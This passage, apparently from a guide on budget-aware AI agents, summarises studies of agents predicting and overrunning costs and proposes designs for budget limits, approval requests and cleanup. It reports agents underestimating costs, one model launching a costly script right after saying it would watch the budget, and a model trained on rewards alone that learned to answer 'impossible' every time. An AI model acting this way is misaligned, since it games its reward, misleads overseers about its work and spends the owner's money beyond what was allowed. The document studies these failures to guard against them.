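| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 7 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 8 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 12 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 5 of 40 |

For every model on every task, ranges that missed were also more often too low than too high, an error that can lead to overspending. On runs that eventually failed, models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget could still be saved.

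The late warnings still had some value. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The calculation leaves out the tokens needed to ask the question at every step.

A simpler forecast may predict cost as well as the models do. In the warehouse task, the researchers also projected each total by assuming that the agent would continue at its average rate so far. The models usually beat this projection for storage space, but for cost the projection was often about as good. A budget program can calculate it without querying the model.

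### What training changes

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these predictions for Sokoban. Before training, it correctly judged whether a run would succeed within budget only 25.5% of the time, worse than always giving the same answer. Training on worked examples raised this to about 90%. Precise ranges were much harder to learn. Only 10.5% of the untrained model's ranges contained the true value. Worked examples raised this to between 26% and 53%, depending mainly on how wide the ranges in the examples were. Further training that rewarded narrow, correct ranges raised one version from 37% to 47%. Trained with rewards alone, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

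Results varied widely between tasks. A model trained on the warehouse task gave cost ranges that were right 78.5% of the time, while one trained on SWE-bench produced no ranges that the researchers could score. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17–36% of their score. A model that has learned to predict puzzle costs therefore may not be able to predict cloud costs.

Training can also change how an agent spends, as Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained small Qwen models to complete requests by writing code, with the total and remaining budget shown at every turn. Untrained models also saw these figures but struggled to succeed within the budget.

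How well the agents kept to a budget depended on the reward used in training. If a success within budget earns 1 point and every other result earns 0, an agent that is failing loses nothing by overspending. If overspending loses the agent a point instead, stopping in time is better than continuing to fail. Of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues compared, a fixed penalty for overspending generally produced the best compliance. The improvements carried over to budgets the agents hadn't seen in training and, for limits on the number of steps, to a different set of tasks. But the researchers trained a separate model for each type of resource, and none of the models managed cloud servers.

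### From tokens to cloud bills

Most of these experiments measured costs that stop when the agent stops, but charges for a server continue. Suppose an agent needs a $3-an-hour server for a two-hour test and correctly predicts a cost of $6. If it forgets to delete the server, the bill reaches $2,160 after 30 days, which is 360 times the predicted cost.

The agents in these experiments also received accurate, current figures or could look them up. Because of the billing lag, a cloud agent that checks Cost Explorer soon after starting a server may conclude that it still has its whole budget. It needs a budget program's running estimate instead, along with the burn rate, so that it can tell how long the money will last. If its servers cost $5 an hour, $40 will run out in eight hours.

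The warehouse task is the most similar to cloud spending because orders commit money long before the results appear and unsold stock keeps adding storage costs. But the simulation ended after 22 weeks, so an agent couldn't accidentally leave the warehouse running indefinitely. Wu and colleagues say that their abstract prices don't carry over to any particular company's billing.

The tendency to underestimate probably carries over to the cloud and may be worse there, because an agent can leave out categories of cost, such as network traffic or leftover disks, as well as misjudge how long its work will take. These experiments didn't measure this, so an owner should test an agent's estimates against real bills before relying on them.

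### What an agent needs when a limit refuses it

A hard stop can waste everything the agent has already spent. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, asked agents built on ten models to process millions of items with a budget of 5 million tokens. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time and were told that the run would end when it reached zero. Even so, 21 of 60 runs hit the token limit, and eight of those delivered no output file.

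In one of the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it needed to monitor the budget. It then started a script that made thousands of paid model calls, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. A cloud agent can make the same mistake with servers, which also keep incurring charges between the agent's checks.

Some of the interrupted work was valuable. When Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without the cutoff, Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent could have avoided both an empty result and an uncontrolled overrun by saving a usable result early and then asking for more money.

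In the experiments by Nabi and Sonthalia, the run ended when the agent reached the limit, so neither shows how an agent behaves after a refusal. The following design is therefore a proposal based on how those runs failed.

When a budget limit blocks a request, the error message should explain why. An agent that sees only "access denied" may try another region or machine size. A better message would be: "This server needs $12 for four hours, and $7 remains. All regions share this budget." The agent can then look for a server that costs no more than $1.75 an hour. The message should also include whether waiting will help, because a limit on calls per minute soon clears, but a monthly budget may not reset for weeks.

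The remaining budget shown to the agent should exclude money reserved for calls in progress and servers still running. Otherwise, the agent may plan to spend the same money twice.

An agent should have a way to ask for more money. Its request should include the amount, low and high estimates of the cost to finish, and a list of what it has completed. The agent should send it to someone who can approve it, through a tool that can't change the limit. Because agents tend to underestimate costs, the approver should expect a second request and may want to release the money in stages. Requests also take up the approver's time, which Wu and colleagues reflected by assigning 520 units to a call to a human, twice as many as to deep research.

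An agent needs a clean-up routine in case the budget program stops it partway through a task. Suppose it is building a test system from a database and three servers, and the program refuses the last server. The database and the other two servers may be useless without it, but they still cost money. The agent should either finish a smaller version or delete what it has built. To delete safely, it needs an accurate list of the resources it created and permission to delete only those.

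Cleanup also costs money. If the budget program blocks every model call once a $100 budget is spent, the agent can't save its work or delete anything. The program could instead block new resources at $90 and keep the last $10 for saving and deleting. That reserve has to cover server charges during the cleanup as well as the agent's tokens. The owner still needs the separate cleanup program in case the agent crashes or doesn't follow the routine.

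### Using estimates within a limit

The value of an agent's warnings depends on what a finished task is worth. Suppose an owner runs 100 tasks with an enforced limit of $10 each, and 30 fail after using the full amount, wasting $300. With savings and errors near the middle of BAGEN's ranges, stopping each task when the agent first outputs "impossible" would save about $150 but end about three tasks that would have succeeded. Stopping early is worthwhile if a finished task is worth less than $50. If it is worth more, the agent should pause and ask a person whether to continue.

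The owner can adjust or drop this rule without risking a runaway bill, because the limit still caps each task at $10. If the agent gives no warnings at all, the 30 failed tasks waste the full $300.
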